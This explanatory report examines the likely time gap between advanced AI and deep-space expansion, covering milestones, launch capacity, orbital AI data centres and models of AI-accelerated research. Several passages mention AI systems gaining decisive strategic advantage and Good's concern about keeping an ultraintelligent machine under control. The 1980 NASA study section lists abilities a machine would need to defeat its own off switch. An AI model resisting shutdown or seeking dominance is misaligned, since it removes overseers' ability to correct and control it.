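# Will Advanced AI and Deep-Space Expansion Arrive Together? The Timing and Its Consequences for the Long-Run Future

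## What it would mean for advanced AI and space expansion to coincide

Some researchers expect that once artificial intelligence (AI) can do the work of human scientists and engineers, factories on the Moon and asteroids will follow within years or decades, and spacecraft will leave for other stars not long after. Older work allowed centuries or even millennia for the same developments. The timing affects who would control the long-run future and how much of it they could make permanent.

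Advanced AI here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work of human researchers and engineers. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, which usually means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Deep-space expansion means industry beyond Earth orbit that grows from local materials without continued supply from Earth, and whatever follows from that industry. The gap between them is the number of years from the arrival of advanced AI to a stated milestone of deep-space expansion.

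If space expansion begins soon after advanced AI arrives, the companies, governments or AI systems with the most capable AI would probably still be ahead when the first off-Earth factories began to multiply. Their lead might then grow into a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for one actor to dominate all others. If a century passes between the two, governments would have time to negotiate treaties, rivals could catch up, and people not yet born would make the decisions about space.

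Some of those decisions could be very hard to reverse. Lock-in happens when some feature of the future, such as who rules or which values prevail, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Settlement could cause lock-in if star systems are defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to take, because whoever arrived first could stay. For this reason, a few philosophers have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, works out its aims before taking irreversible steps such as interstellar settlement. A short gap between advanced AI and space expansion would leave little time for this reflection unless people deliberately wait to expand.

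Arguments about the gap between advanced AI and space expansion often mix up what physics permits, what engineers estimate is feasible, and what people would choose to do. A probe may be physically possible but beyond anyone's ability to build, and a government that could build one might decide against it.

### Milestones and windows

The claim that advanced AI and space expansion will coincide is meaningful only if it specifies a milestone and a window of years. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of starting work. A finished design, a prototype or a fleet leaving the solar system could each satisfy that prediction, and these might be decades apart. Epoch AI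 recommends first defining the technology, then stating the assumptions about AI (how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they can operate), and then estimating a time.

The nearest milestone is self-sustaining off-Earth industry, meaning factories on the Moon, on asteroids or farther out that would keep growing if shipments from Earth stopped. Satellites and data centres in Earth orbit do not count, however many there are, and neither does a lunar base that depends on deliveries. The hardest requirement is completeness, which *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, calls "closure". A closed system can supply itself with every material, part and assembly technique it needs to operate. A factory that made 99% of its own mass but imported its computer chips would not qualify, although a small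 stock of chips might keep it growing for years.

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing a notable share of its output. Estimating when one will exist requires a threshold for "notable", and 1% is a reasonable choice. The exact threshold has a limited effect on the date because a swarm whose energy goes into building more collectors grows by repeated doubling, and growing from 1% to 100% of the Sun's output takes fewer than seven doublings. If the swarm doubled every year, a higher threshold would delay the date by less than seven years, provided that growth did not slow near the end.

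The first interstellar settlement launch is the departure of a craft able to found a lasting settlement at another star. Voyager 1 has reached interstellar space but does not qualify because it cannot build anything. The usual candidate is a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that can build copies of itself from materials at its destination and send them onward. Launch is a better milestone than arrival because it may be the last point at which anyone can reverse the decision, and because travel times would otherwise dominate the calculation of whether expansion coincides with advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light would take around a decade to reach the ten closest star systems and 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies within range.

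The energy needed to launch a first probe does not require a Dyson swarm. In relativity, a mass *m* has kinetic energy (γ − 1)*mc*², and at 99% of light speed γ is about 7.1. A one-kilogram probe would therefore need roughly 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, about what the whole world now uses in eight hours. This is a physical minimum that excludes losses during launch and the fuel for braking at the destination, which could weigh far more than the payload. Still, it means the obstacle to a first probe is mostly knowing how to build and launch it.

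Windows of 10, 30 and 100 years are useful for judging whether the two coincide. Ten years after advanced AI, many of the same leaders and companies would still be in charge. Thirty years is about a generation. After a hundred, almost nobody who took part in the first decisions would be alive, barring large advances in medicine. Suppose, for illustration, that off-Earth industry became self-sustaining 8 years after advanced AI, that a swarm captured 1% of the Sun's output after 25, and that the first settlement craft left after 60. Industry would then coincide with AI on all three windows, the swarm on the 30-year and 100-year windows, and the launch only on the 100-year window. Whether AI and space expansion arrive together therefore depends on which milestone and which window are used.

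The gap between advanced AI and space expansion starts when advanced AI arrives, so forecasts of that date, which differ by decades, do not by themselves change its length.

### The possible orders

Given a milestone and a window, four outcomes are possible. AI may come first with a short gap, so that the milestone falls inside the window. People who expect this usually have two feedback loops in mind. One is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise very fast. The other is an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast once machines can build and run the factories that make more machines. Automated factories would produce the hardware that AI designs.

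AI may also arrive long before space expansion. Some experiments take years however clever the experimenter is, closure may be hard to achieve, or governments may forbid expansion. Whether a gap counts as long depends on the window, so a 50-year gap is long on the 30-year window but short on the 100-year one.

Space expansion could also come first, which would make the gap negative. Off-Earth industry, as defined here, does not require advanced AI. Human crews, remote control from Earth and ordinary automation could in principle do the work. The order can also differ between milestones, with a growing lunar industry before advanced AI and a Dyson swarm after it. An interstellar settlement launch is the hardest milestone to imagine without advanced AI, because a probe light-years from home has to run itself. But it is not impossible, since Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) note in *Eternity in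 six hours* that a ship with human couples, life support and an onboard factory would count as a self-replicating probe, although an impractical one weighing thousands of tons.

Finally, advanced AI, space expansion, or both may never happen. AI research could stall, a catastrophe could end both projects, or whoever controls advanced AI could choose not to expand into space. The gap between the two arrival dates would then be undefined. A forecast has to give this outcome its own probability, because averaging only over futures in which expansion happens would make expansion look sooner and more certain than it is.

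### The physical scale

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth receives about one part in two billion of that, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that human energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight Earth receives.

Human energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal all the sunlight reaching Earth, and then about 31 more times to equal the Sun's whole output. At 2% growth a year, each doubling takes 35 years, so all 44 would take around 1,500 years. They would take 44 years if energy use doubled every year, and less than four if it doubled every month. Whether machines could sustain such fast growth is a separate engineering question. People who agree about the physics can therefore disagree by a factor of several hundred about how long this would take, because they assume different doubling times.

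Most of that climb could not happen on Earth because the planet would overheat. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as Earth receives from sunlight, the planet would warm by tens of degrees centigrade. An industrial explosion that ran for long enough would therefore have to move off Earth or stop.

Nearly all the matter and energy that anyone could ever use is outside the solar system. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a craft leaving now could still reach, given the speed of light and cosmic expansion. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it contains about 10 billion galaxies with around 100 billion stars each, or some 10²¹ stars. If whoever launches first gains control of these resources, the circumstances of the first launches matter more than almost anything that could happen on Earth afterwards, at least to those who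 measure the future by its total size.

### How the two ideas came together

The idea of a machine that builds its own successors is older than spaceflight. In the 1940s, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann took it up against a common objection. The objection was that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy, and since the description is part of the machine, it must also contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

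Freitas and Gilbreath recount von Neumann's first answer, a machine in a "sea" of spare parts with its instructions on a tape. The machine picks up parts and throws them back until it finds the one the instructions call for. It joins the parts in order until it has built a duplicate of its own body, then copies the tape onto the duplicate's blank tape and switches the duplicate on. Because the machine copies the tape as it stands, the tape never has to describe itself, and the regress stops. Von Neumann later gave a formal demonstration for a more abstract machine, a pattern on a grid of cells that can each take one of 29 states. But his proof left closure unsolved, because the parts in the "sea" came ready-made, and a factory on the Moon would have to make its own from rock.

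The argument about AI came from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument is about design, and much of the present dispute is about how quickly anyone could build what the machines had designed.

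Writing on space developed separately. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors, and that astronomers could look for the waste heat. In the 1970s Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, proposed large rotating colonies, built from lunar material, whose residents would make solar power satellites for Earth. In a 1979 study listed by the National Space Society, the aerospace company General Dynamics concluded that the Moon could supply 90% of the material for power satellites, and that using lunar material would become cost-effective beyond 30 satellites.

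O'Neill's plan relied on people living and working in space, which is expensive. In 1980, NASA estimated that an astronaut's time on a spacewalk cost about $10,000 an hour, compared with $10 to $100 for a worker on the ground. This was a strong reason to send robots, and robots that could build more robots were an obvious but divisive next idea. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a remark from the period that the concept had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters".

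The summer study of 1980 brought the two lines of thought together. It followed a NASA study group on machine intelligence and robotics chaired by the astronomer Carl Sagan, and 18 university teachers worked with 15 NASA engineers for ten weeks. One of their teams designed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, run on local materials and reproduce its mass in a year. The whole study was about machine intelligence, and the team's chapter in Freitas and Gilbreath cites Good's paper. The team expected both advanced AI and replicating systems "in the next several decades" and warned that artificial intelligences could become adversaries. It listed the abilities a machine would need to defeat its own off switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its programs and rebuilding its hardware. The team also repeated a description of the replicating factory as "the last machine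 we need ever build", which is nearly Good's phrase about the ultraintelligent machine.

This was already a forecast that AI and space expansion would coincide, but with people doing the research behind it. The factory needed AI, and the study's preface urged NASA to fund university AI research because qualified researchers were scarce. A journal summary of the study, also titled *Advanced automation for space missions*, discussed making its missions feasible by the end of the century. No lunar factory had been built by then, which is a reason to be wary of dates in this field, including recent ones.

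Three decades later Armstrong and Sandberg, working out how humanity could send probes to other galaxies, again assumed both AI and self-replicating machines, but they allowed "the next few millennia" for both to become available. The expectation of a short gap depends on AI doing the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably deliver a century of technological progress in under a decade. They expect an industrial explosion to follow, and they think widespread settlement of other star systems looks feasible soon after the first off-Earth industry. A delay at any of these steps would delay everything after it. Epoch AI wrote in July 2026 that almost nobody was estimating how long specific technologies would take to develop under explicit assumptions about AI. Its writers could think of only one public example, a study of solar power.

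## Spaceflight today and the move of AI computing into orbit

Everything that operates in space today came from Earth on a rocket. Without advanced AI, the speed of space expansion would therefore depend first on how much mass rockets can lift and at what price.

Rockets carried 3,194 tonnes of payload in 2025, the highest annual total so far, according to *Satellite statistics* on astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website, Jonathan's Space Pages. *Global Orbital Space Launches*, by the consultancy BryceTech, puts the total at 2,712 tonnes. Such totals are partly guesswork because many owners do not disclose what their satellites weigh. Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026) reported that launch attempts rose by 25% in 2025, to 329, and the rocket company SpaceX made about half of them. But the tonnage may not grow in 2026. McDowell had counted 2,121 tonnes by late September, a pace of about 2,850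 tonnes for the year.

Launch prices are harder to establish because most companies do not publish them, as the OECD noted in *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026). Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* gives a current range of $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram.

In a January 2026 application to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US satellite regulator, SpaceX discussed launching a million tonnes of satellites a year (Forrester, 2026, *SpaceX wants 1m extra satellites*). That is about 310 times the 2025 record and 57 times the mass of everything now in Earth orbit, which the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) puts at a little over 17,500 tonnes. If annual launch mass grew by 25% a year, it would take about 26 years to reach a million tonnes.

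### Starship and its rivals

Faster growth than that depends mainly on Starship, the two-stage rocket that SpaceX is designing to be fully reusable. The company had spent more than $15 billion on it by May 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX's upgraded Starship V3 completes debut test flight from Texas* (2026).

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th test flight. It lost an engine on each stage but released 26 working satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, as Universe Today reported in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*. On the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the upper stage for the first time, but the booster ran low on fuel and came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

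Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, lists the work remaining on Starship. SpaceX has reflown boosters twice, after waits of about four and seven months, but has never reflown an upper stage. It has also never refuelled a Starship in orbit, which every deep-space mission will require because a ship with full tanks would be too heavy to launch. Elon Musk expects each such mission to need six to eight tanker flights, and some outside experts have said as many as 22.

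Musk's target is 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, or more than one an hour. Starship's two orbital flights so far were 46 days apart.

Starship's rivals are further behind. Blue Origin, founded by Jeff Bezos, landed a booster of its New Glenn rocket in 2025. But New Glenn had flown only three times by May 2026, and investigators were still looking into a fault on the third flight, according to *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026). In China, a state-owned company recovered its first orbital booster in 2026 by catching it in a net at sea. According to the OECD, only the United States and China have recovered orbital boosters.

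### The Moon and the use of local materials

NASA's Artemis programme sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. The next mission, Artemis III, was meant to land there, but in February NASA changed it into a docking rehearsal in Earth orbit. NASA (2026) now plans the rehearsal for 2027 and the programme's first landing for 2028. Outside experts doubt the 2028 date, and China aims to land its own astronauts by 2030, according to Geo News's *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026). NASA also wants a base near the lunar south pole by about 2032, which would still depend on deliveries from Earth. Next Wave Wire's *NASA Alters Course in Moon Push* (2026) puts the base's cost at roughly $20 billion.

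People have barely begun to use materials found in space. The MOXIE instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. In 2023 NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission brought back about the same weight of material from the asteroid Bennu, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and in 2024 China's Chang'e-6 returned nearly two kilograms of soil from the far side of the Moon. AstroForge, a start-up that hopes to mine asteroids for platinum, lost contact with its first deep-space probe soon after launch in 2025. Varda Space Industries has processed drug crystals in Earth orbit and landed them in capsules, but the ingredients and equipment came from Earth. Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil in a laboratory on Earth.

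Each of these demonstrations covers a single step. A self-sustaining industry would have to link hundreds of such steps, from digging and smelting to making motors and replacing worn parts. Today's space industry makes almost none of its mass from local material.

Nobody knows how to build a factory that could grow unaided off Earth, and this is probably a bigger obstacle than launch capacity. The 100-ton seed factory that NASA's summer study proposed in 1980 would equal about 3% of the mass that rockets lifted in 2025. Getting it to the Moon would take several times its weight in propellant, but a refuelled Starship might manage it in a handful of trips. Rockets are improving quickly, while closure, the share of its own parts that a factory can make, is hardly improving at all. Without advanced AI, off-Earth industry that grows unaided therefore looks at least several decades away, and a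 much longer wait would not be surprising.

### Why AI companies want to compute in orbit

AI is already changing spaceflight by giving companies a commercial reason to put far more hardware in orbit. Training and running AI models takes data centres, which are getting harder to power on the ground. A large new data centre in the United States or Europe waits five to eight years for a grid connection, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*. Local opposition is growing too. In the November 2026 midterm elections, American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres, as CBS News reported in *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. Data centres in orbit would run on sunlight instead of the grid and would have no residents nearby.

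SpaceX has the largest plan. It asked the FCC to approve up to a million satellites that would work as data centres, a constellation it calls Starmind. Days later, on 2 February 2026, it acquired Musk's AI company xAI, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX now develops AI models, builds satellites and owns the rockets that launch them. It sold shares to the public in June partly on the basis of this combination.

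The FCC approved Starmind on 25 November 2026. Amazon's satellite subsidiary, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had all opposed the application, with objections that included the risk of collisions and of satellites failing before disposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The approval is little evidence that the plan will work. SpaceX has until November 2033 to get a first satellite running, and the OECD warns that companies sometimes file for huge constellations to reserve frequencies or to signal ambition.

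Google has been more cautious. On 1 October 2026 it launched the first satellite of Project Suncatcher, a research project on orbital data centres (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four of Google's AI chips, which answer simple queries for 15 minutes at a time because longer runs would produce too much heat. Google wants to find out whether the chips work in space at all. Travis Beals, who leads the project, called the mission "a very minimal test" in an interview (WXXI News, 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*). The start-up Starcloud had already flown a single Nvidia chip in November 2025.

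Suncatcher's solar panels produce about one kilowatt. SpaceX's application describes adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year, a hundred million times as much.

### How an orbital data centre would work

The main attraction of orbit for AI computing is sunlight. A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night is almost never in Earth's shadow, so it needs no heavy batteries. Each square metre facing the Sun there receives about 1,360 watts almost continuously. A good desert site averages perhaps 250 watts once night and weather are included, so the same panel collects more than five times as much energy in orbit.

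Cooling is harder, even though space is cold, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite has to pump its heat into large panels that radiate it as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power a surface radiates as εσ*AT*⁴, where *A* is its area, *T* its absolute temperature, σ a physical constant and ε a measure of how well the surface emits. With ε at 0.9, a panel at 60°C radiates about 630 watts per square metre from each face.

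New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes a Starmind satellite with 110 square metres of double-sided radiator and a solar array that peaks at 250 kilowatts. At 60°C, those radiators would shed about 140 kilowatts, before subtracting the heat they absorb from Earth. To shed all 250 kilowatts, they would need to average about 113°C, which is hot for electronics. So either the satellites will seldom run at full power or the final design will need more radiator. Beals says radiators are among the heaviest parts of Google's prototype.

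A single particle of radiation can flip a bit in a chip and corrupt a calculation, and the accumulated dose slowly degrades the circuits. Before the launch, Google exposed its chips to a proton beam that delivered radiation equivalent to five years in orbit. The satellite, which Google hopes to run for a year, will test the chips against the real mixture of particles in orbit, along with vacuum and extreme temperatures.

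Data links limit what the satellites can be used for. Answering a user's question needs only a modest connection to the ground, but training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results continuously. Because laser links carry less data over longer distances, Google's long-term design puts 81 satellites in a cluster one kilometre in radius. Google plans to test the laser links with two satellites in 2027.

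Repairs are also harder in orbit than on the ground, where a technician can swap a faulty chip in minutes. Brandon Lucia, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who considers much of the technology proven at the research level, says the cost and complexity of upkeep rise in orbit by "a factor of 10, maybe a factor of 100", according to Mediasat's *Google sends prototype satellite for space data centers into orbit* (2026). Operators would probably leave broken chips in place and launch spares.

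### What it would cost

For computing in orbit, launch alone now costs four to eight times as much as the ground electricity it would save over five years. In its application, SpaceX assumes 100 kilowatts per tonne of satellite, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At current prices of $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, launching each kilowatt would cost $15,000 to $29,000. Running a kilowatt of computing in a ground data centre for five years would use about 44,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost around $3,500 at 8 cents each.

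The two sums are equal when launch costs about $350 per kilogram. But nobody has flown a satellite with that much power for its weight. If a satellite with the same power weighed twice as much, launch would have to cost $175 per kilogram for the sums to be equal. Google thinks orbital computing could become feasible around 2035 if launch costs fall to roughly $200 per kilogram.

In a similar calculation, Space Insider estimated that 1,000 AI chips would need more than 16 tonnes of hardware, and that launching it would cost about $74,000 per chip on SpaceX's current Falcon 9 rocket and about $1,600 per chip at the company's long-term target for Starship. The Falcon 9 figure implies around $4,500 per kilogram, well above the range given earlier, so the true gap may be wider than the first comparison suggests.

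Both calculations leave out equipment: the building, cooling equipment and grid connection for a ground data centre, and the satellite itself for an orbital one. They also leave out the chips, which both kinds of data centre need and which cost far more than the power. A chip that draws about a kilowatt sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so five years of free electricity would save only about a tenth of its price.

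That makes cheap power a weak reason to go to orbit. Avoiding delay is a better one, since a company that waits six years for a grid connection loses much more than it would spend on electricity. But it could also avoid the wait by building gas turbines or a solar farm next to a data centre on the ground, where technicians could still make repairs.

The OECD concludes that the technologies are largely unproven at scale and that the business depends on substantial falls in launch and orbital operating costs. SpaceX has similarly warned investors that its plans for orbital computing and lunar industry rely on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable, as Reuters reported in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). SpaceX's warning is weaker evidence than it looks because, unlike the OECD, the company has a legal motive to give it.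 US law requires companies to disclose such risks, and disclosure protects them from lawsuits.

### How far to trust the timetables

In January 2026 Musk called computing in space a "no-brainer" that was two to three years away, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. SpaceX told investors that it expects to start deploying computing satellites as early as 2028. Bezos has given a timeline of 20 years for large orbital data centres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). These dates are partly compatible, because a company could launch its first computing satellites in 2028 and still lose money on them until 2035 or later.

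SpaceX has a long record of missing its dates. NASA hired it in 2021 to build a lunar lander for launch in 2024, but the first landing is now planned for 2028, possibly with Blue Origin's lander instead. In March 2025 a NASA official hoped that SpaceX would transfer propellant in orbit that year, according to *Artemis II on Track, But NASA Awaits Starship Milestones for Artemis III* (2025), but it had not done so by mid-November 2026. Musk predicted in 2025 that Starship would be "flying frequently with real payloads next year", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk says SpaceX could control nearly all orbital payloads by 2027* (2025). By mid-November 2026, Starship had put working satellites into orbit on two flights.

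NASA also misses its target dates. Artemis II flew two years late, partly because engineers had to work out why the capsule's heat shield had lost material on an earlier flight.

If the lander is ready in 2028, it will have taken seven years instead of three. Stretching SpaceX's current timelines by the same factor would move the first computing satellites from 2028 to about 2031, and 10,000 launches a year from 2030 to about 2035. One project is a poor basis for this adjustment, and even 2035 may be too early, since SpaceX needed ten years after first landing a Falcon 9 booster in 2015 to reach 165 flights a year. Still, no other rocket flew that often in 2025, and many people once doubted that reusable boosters would pay. SpaceX's record suggests that it often does what it announces, but years late.

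### Whether this brings AI and space expansion together

SpaceX told the FCC that Starmind would be "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilisation", meaning one that uses the whole output of its star. It would be a very small step. A million satellites at 250 kilowatts each would produce 250 gigawatts, about half of average US electricity use. A Dyson swarm that captured 1% of the Sun's output would produce about 15 trillion times as much.

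Starmind would also depend on Earth for as long as it ran. At SpaceX's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne, a million of these satellites would weigh 2.5 million tonnes. If each lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch 500,000 tonnes a year just to replace worn-out satellites, more than 150 times what the world launched in 2025. If launches stopped, the constellation would be gone within a decade or so. The constellation itself would therefore not bring deep-space expansion any nearer.

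Moving AI computing into orbit could still indirectly shorten the gap between advanced AI and deep-space expansion, because AI companies have much more to spend than space agencies. Google's parent company alone expects to invest $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, around nine times the price of NASA's lunar base. If some of that money pays for Starship and for factories that build satellites by the thousand, far more launch capacity will be available when advanced AI arrives. This head start matters most if growth after advanced AI is slow. Going from 3,000 tonnes a year to a million takes a little over eight doublings. Having that capacity in advance would save about eight years at most if automated industry could double its output every year, but more than 80 if each doubling took a decade.

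Starship would make a lunar factory cheaper to send but harder to justify for any customer in Earth orbit. In 1979, General Dynamics expected lunar material to pay for itself at a scale of 30 power satellites of about 10 gigawatts each, or 300 gigawatts in all. Starmind would come close to that scale, and its solar panels, radiators and frames are the kind of heavy, simple parts that a lunar factory might make first, with chips sent up from Earth. But General Dynamics was comparing the Moon with the expensive rockets of its day. If Starship brings launch down to $200 per kilogram, a lunar factory would have to deliver parts for less than it costs to make them on Earth and launch them at that price.

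## How far AI could shorten the research behind deep-space technology

The first step from advanced AI to deep-space expansion is producing working designs for off-Earth factories and interstellar probes. This step is research and engineering, so AI would affect it most directly. How much time AI saves depends on what share of the work is thinking rather than waiting for tests.

### A century of progress in a decade

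*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the most detailed argument that AI could greatly shorten this research. It starts with the number of AI researchers that the world's chips could run. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

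MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Measured by how often each doubles, AI effort grows about 80 times as fast. Either way, once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would begin to rise far faster than it ever has.

Current trends may not last that long, so they also work out a conservative case. It assumes that AI matches human researchers only after training runs have stopped growing for lack of electricity. It also leaves out the feedback loop in which AI improves its own software, though they think there is a roughly even chance that such a loop would make progress accelerate. AI research effort would then grow fivefold a year, with a doubling from additional chips and a 2.5-fold gain from better algorithms. Over ten years, it would grow about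 ten-million-fold.

Ten million times the effort would not bring ten million times the progress. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and the easiest discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent both effects in one equation, where *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and α is a constant:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*⁰·⁷⁵ ÷ *A*²·⁴

The exponent 0.75 means that having a hundred times as many researchers makes research only about 30 times as fast. The exponent 2.4 means that after technology doubles, the same researchers improve it at only about a fifth of the previous rate. This second exponent comes from economic data for 1930 to 2015. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year, which is close to the historical pace.

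By this equation, research effort must grow roughly a thousandfold, doubling every year, to fit a century of progress into ten years. The conservative case provides ten thousand times that increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

That result assumes research is purely cognitive work. To account for laboratories and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse give cognitive work a weight of 70% and physical work and capital 30%. Even if the physical part never grew, a further, nearly fourfold increase in cognitive work would make up for this at the start of a tenfold speed-up. They round this up to tenfold, which raises the required increase in effort from a thousandfold to 10,000-fold. The conservative case still exceeds that requirement by a factor of a thousand.

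The equation's weak point is its form, which implies that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. Some questions can be answered only by experiment.

A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a different equation, based on a suggestion by the economist Phil Trammell. It assumes that AI researchers take on the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel first, so each new batch of researchers finds less to do without waiting for an experiment. The pace of progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort, and ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast. If effort grew fivefold each year, it would reach that level only at the end of the decade, and the average speed-up would be about seven, enough for 70 years of progress in ten. The equation also leaves out the fact that discoveries get harder to make. MacAskill and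 Moorhouse concede that under this version "the case no longer seems clear".

MacAskill and Moorhouse still consider a century's worth of technological progress in a decade more likely than not. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most informative experiments, reuse old data, and replace some tests with simulations in fields such as materials science and robotics. Robots could eventually run more experiments in parallel. They also accept that extra research effort may take a fixed few years to produce new technology, which would delay the decade of rapid progress but not prevent it.

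Their other reply is that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest one. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology might advance enough to add up to a century's worth of progress. This argument works for the economy as a whole, but a spacecraft needs all of its essential parts, so a century of average progress could still leave a probe without an engine.

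Some writers on space overlook this difference. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that a century of economic growth in a decade would make it plausible to develop space within two decades. That may be right, but the growth figure alone does not establish it.

### The claim that a year or two would be enough

Epoch AI quotes Cotra's much stronger prediction of near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of superhuman agents. She also names molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things with atomic precision) as a likely result. Her one or two years start later than the gap does, because those agents are closer to superintelligence than to advanced AI. If superintelligence came three years after advanced AI, her prediction would put the spacecraft four or five years after advanced AI.

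She described how this might happen in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. She thinks AI will probably outperform the best human experts at every job that can be done remotely in the early 2030s. Within perhaps another year or two, it could control enough robots to build its own chips and factories. She sees a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the age of hunter-gatherers.

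In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that an AI population able to sustain itself without people would eventually have to develop science far beyond the human frontier. She doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. But her estimate covers how quickly companies that already build chips and data centres would automate, and no comparable industry exists for near-light-speed spacecraft.

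Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the two sides of this dispute draw on different periods of history. People who expect slow change point out that rich economies have grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, with no visible jump when electricity, radio and computers arrived. They also expect any story of rapid progress to leave out obstacles that appear only when somebody tries to build the technology. People who expect fast change look at the past 10,000 years and see growth speeding up, from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. They think specific bottlenecks might lower an extreme growth rate, but see no reason why bottlenecks would hold it to 2%.

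We can't learn much from either record about how long a particular spacecraft would take to develop. Growth of 2% a year is an average over thousands of technologies, some of which took five years to develop and others fifty.

### Estimating the difficulty of one technology

JS Denain and Anson Ho make this complaint in an essay published by Epoch AI, though they speak for themselves and not for the institute. They find it plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce AI much better than human experts, but they are less sure that a shortage of excellent workers is the main obstacle to futuristic technology.

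Their method is to define a technology, set assumptions about AI, and then estimate how long development would take. For a self-replicating probe, the definition might include launching copies at a large fraction of light speed, and the assumptions might be that each AI worker is as capable as a good remote employee and needs one Nvidia H100 chip. Repeating the estimate with workers who think a hundred times faster would show how much thinking speed affects the result.

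Epoch AI considers the objection that this question has already been studied. Economists have estimated how AI might affect growth, but we could not tell from a hundredfold rise in world output whether anyone had reached another star. Other writers point to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, as proof that physical things can multiply quickly, although AI-run factories may differ greatly from flies. The closest existing work is exploratory engineering, which looks for a detailed and plausible route to a technology that nobody can yet build. Armstrong and Sandberg's study of intergalactic probes is an example, but such studies do not usually specify what AI could do.

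Damon Binder's solar power study, the one exception Denain and Ho could think of, may not fill this gap either. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, which analyzes the same problem, looks for the energy system that could most quickly generate as much energy as it took to build, while "allowing for decades of engineering advances". It estimates how fast a finished design might multiply, but not how long AI would take to make those advances.

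A further objection is that the future is too uncertain for such work to be useful. Epoch AI answers with two successes. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. In his rocket equation, the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full mass to its empty mass. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and drag. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so a single-stage rocket must weigh 8.5 times as much full as empty. Gunpowder gives roughly one kilometre per second, so the rocket would have to weigh 12,000 times as much full as empty. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel without building anything.

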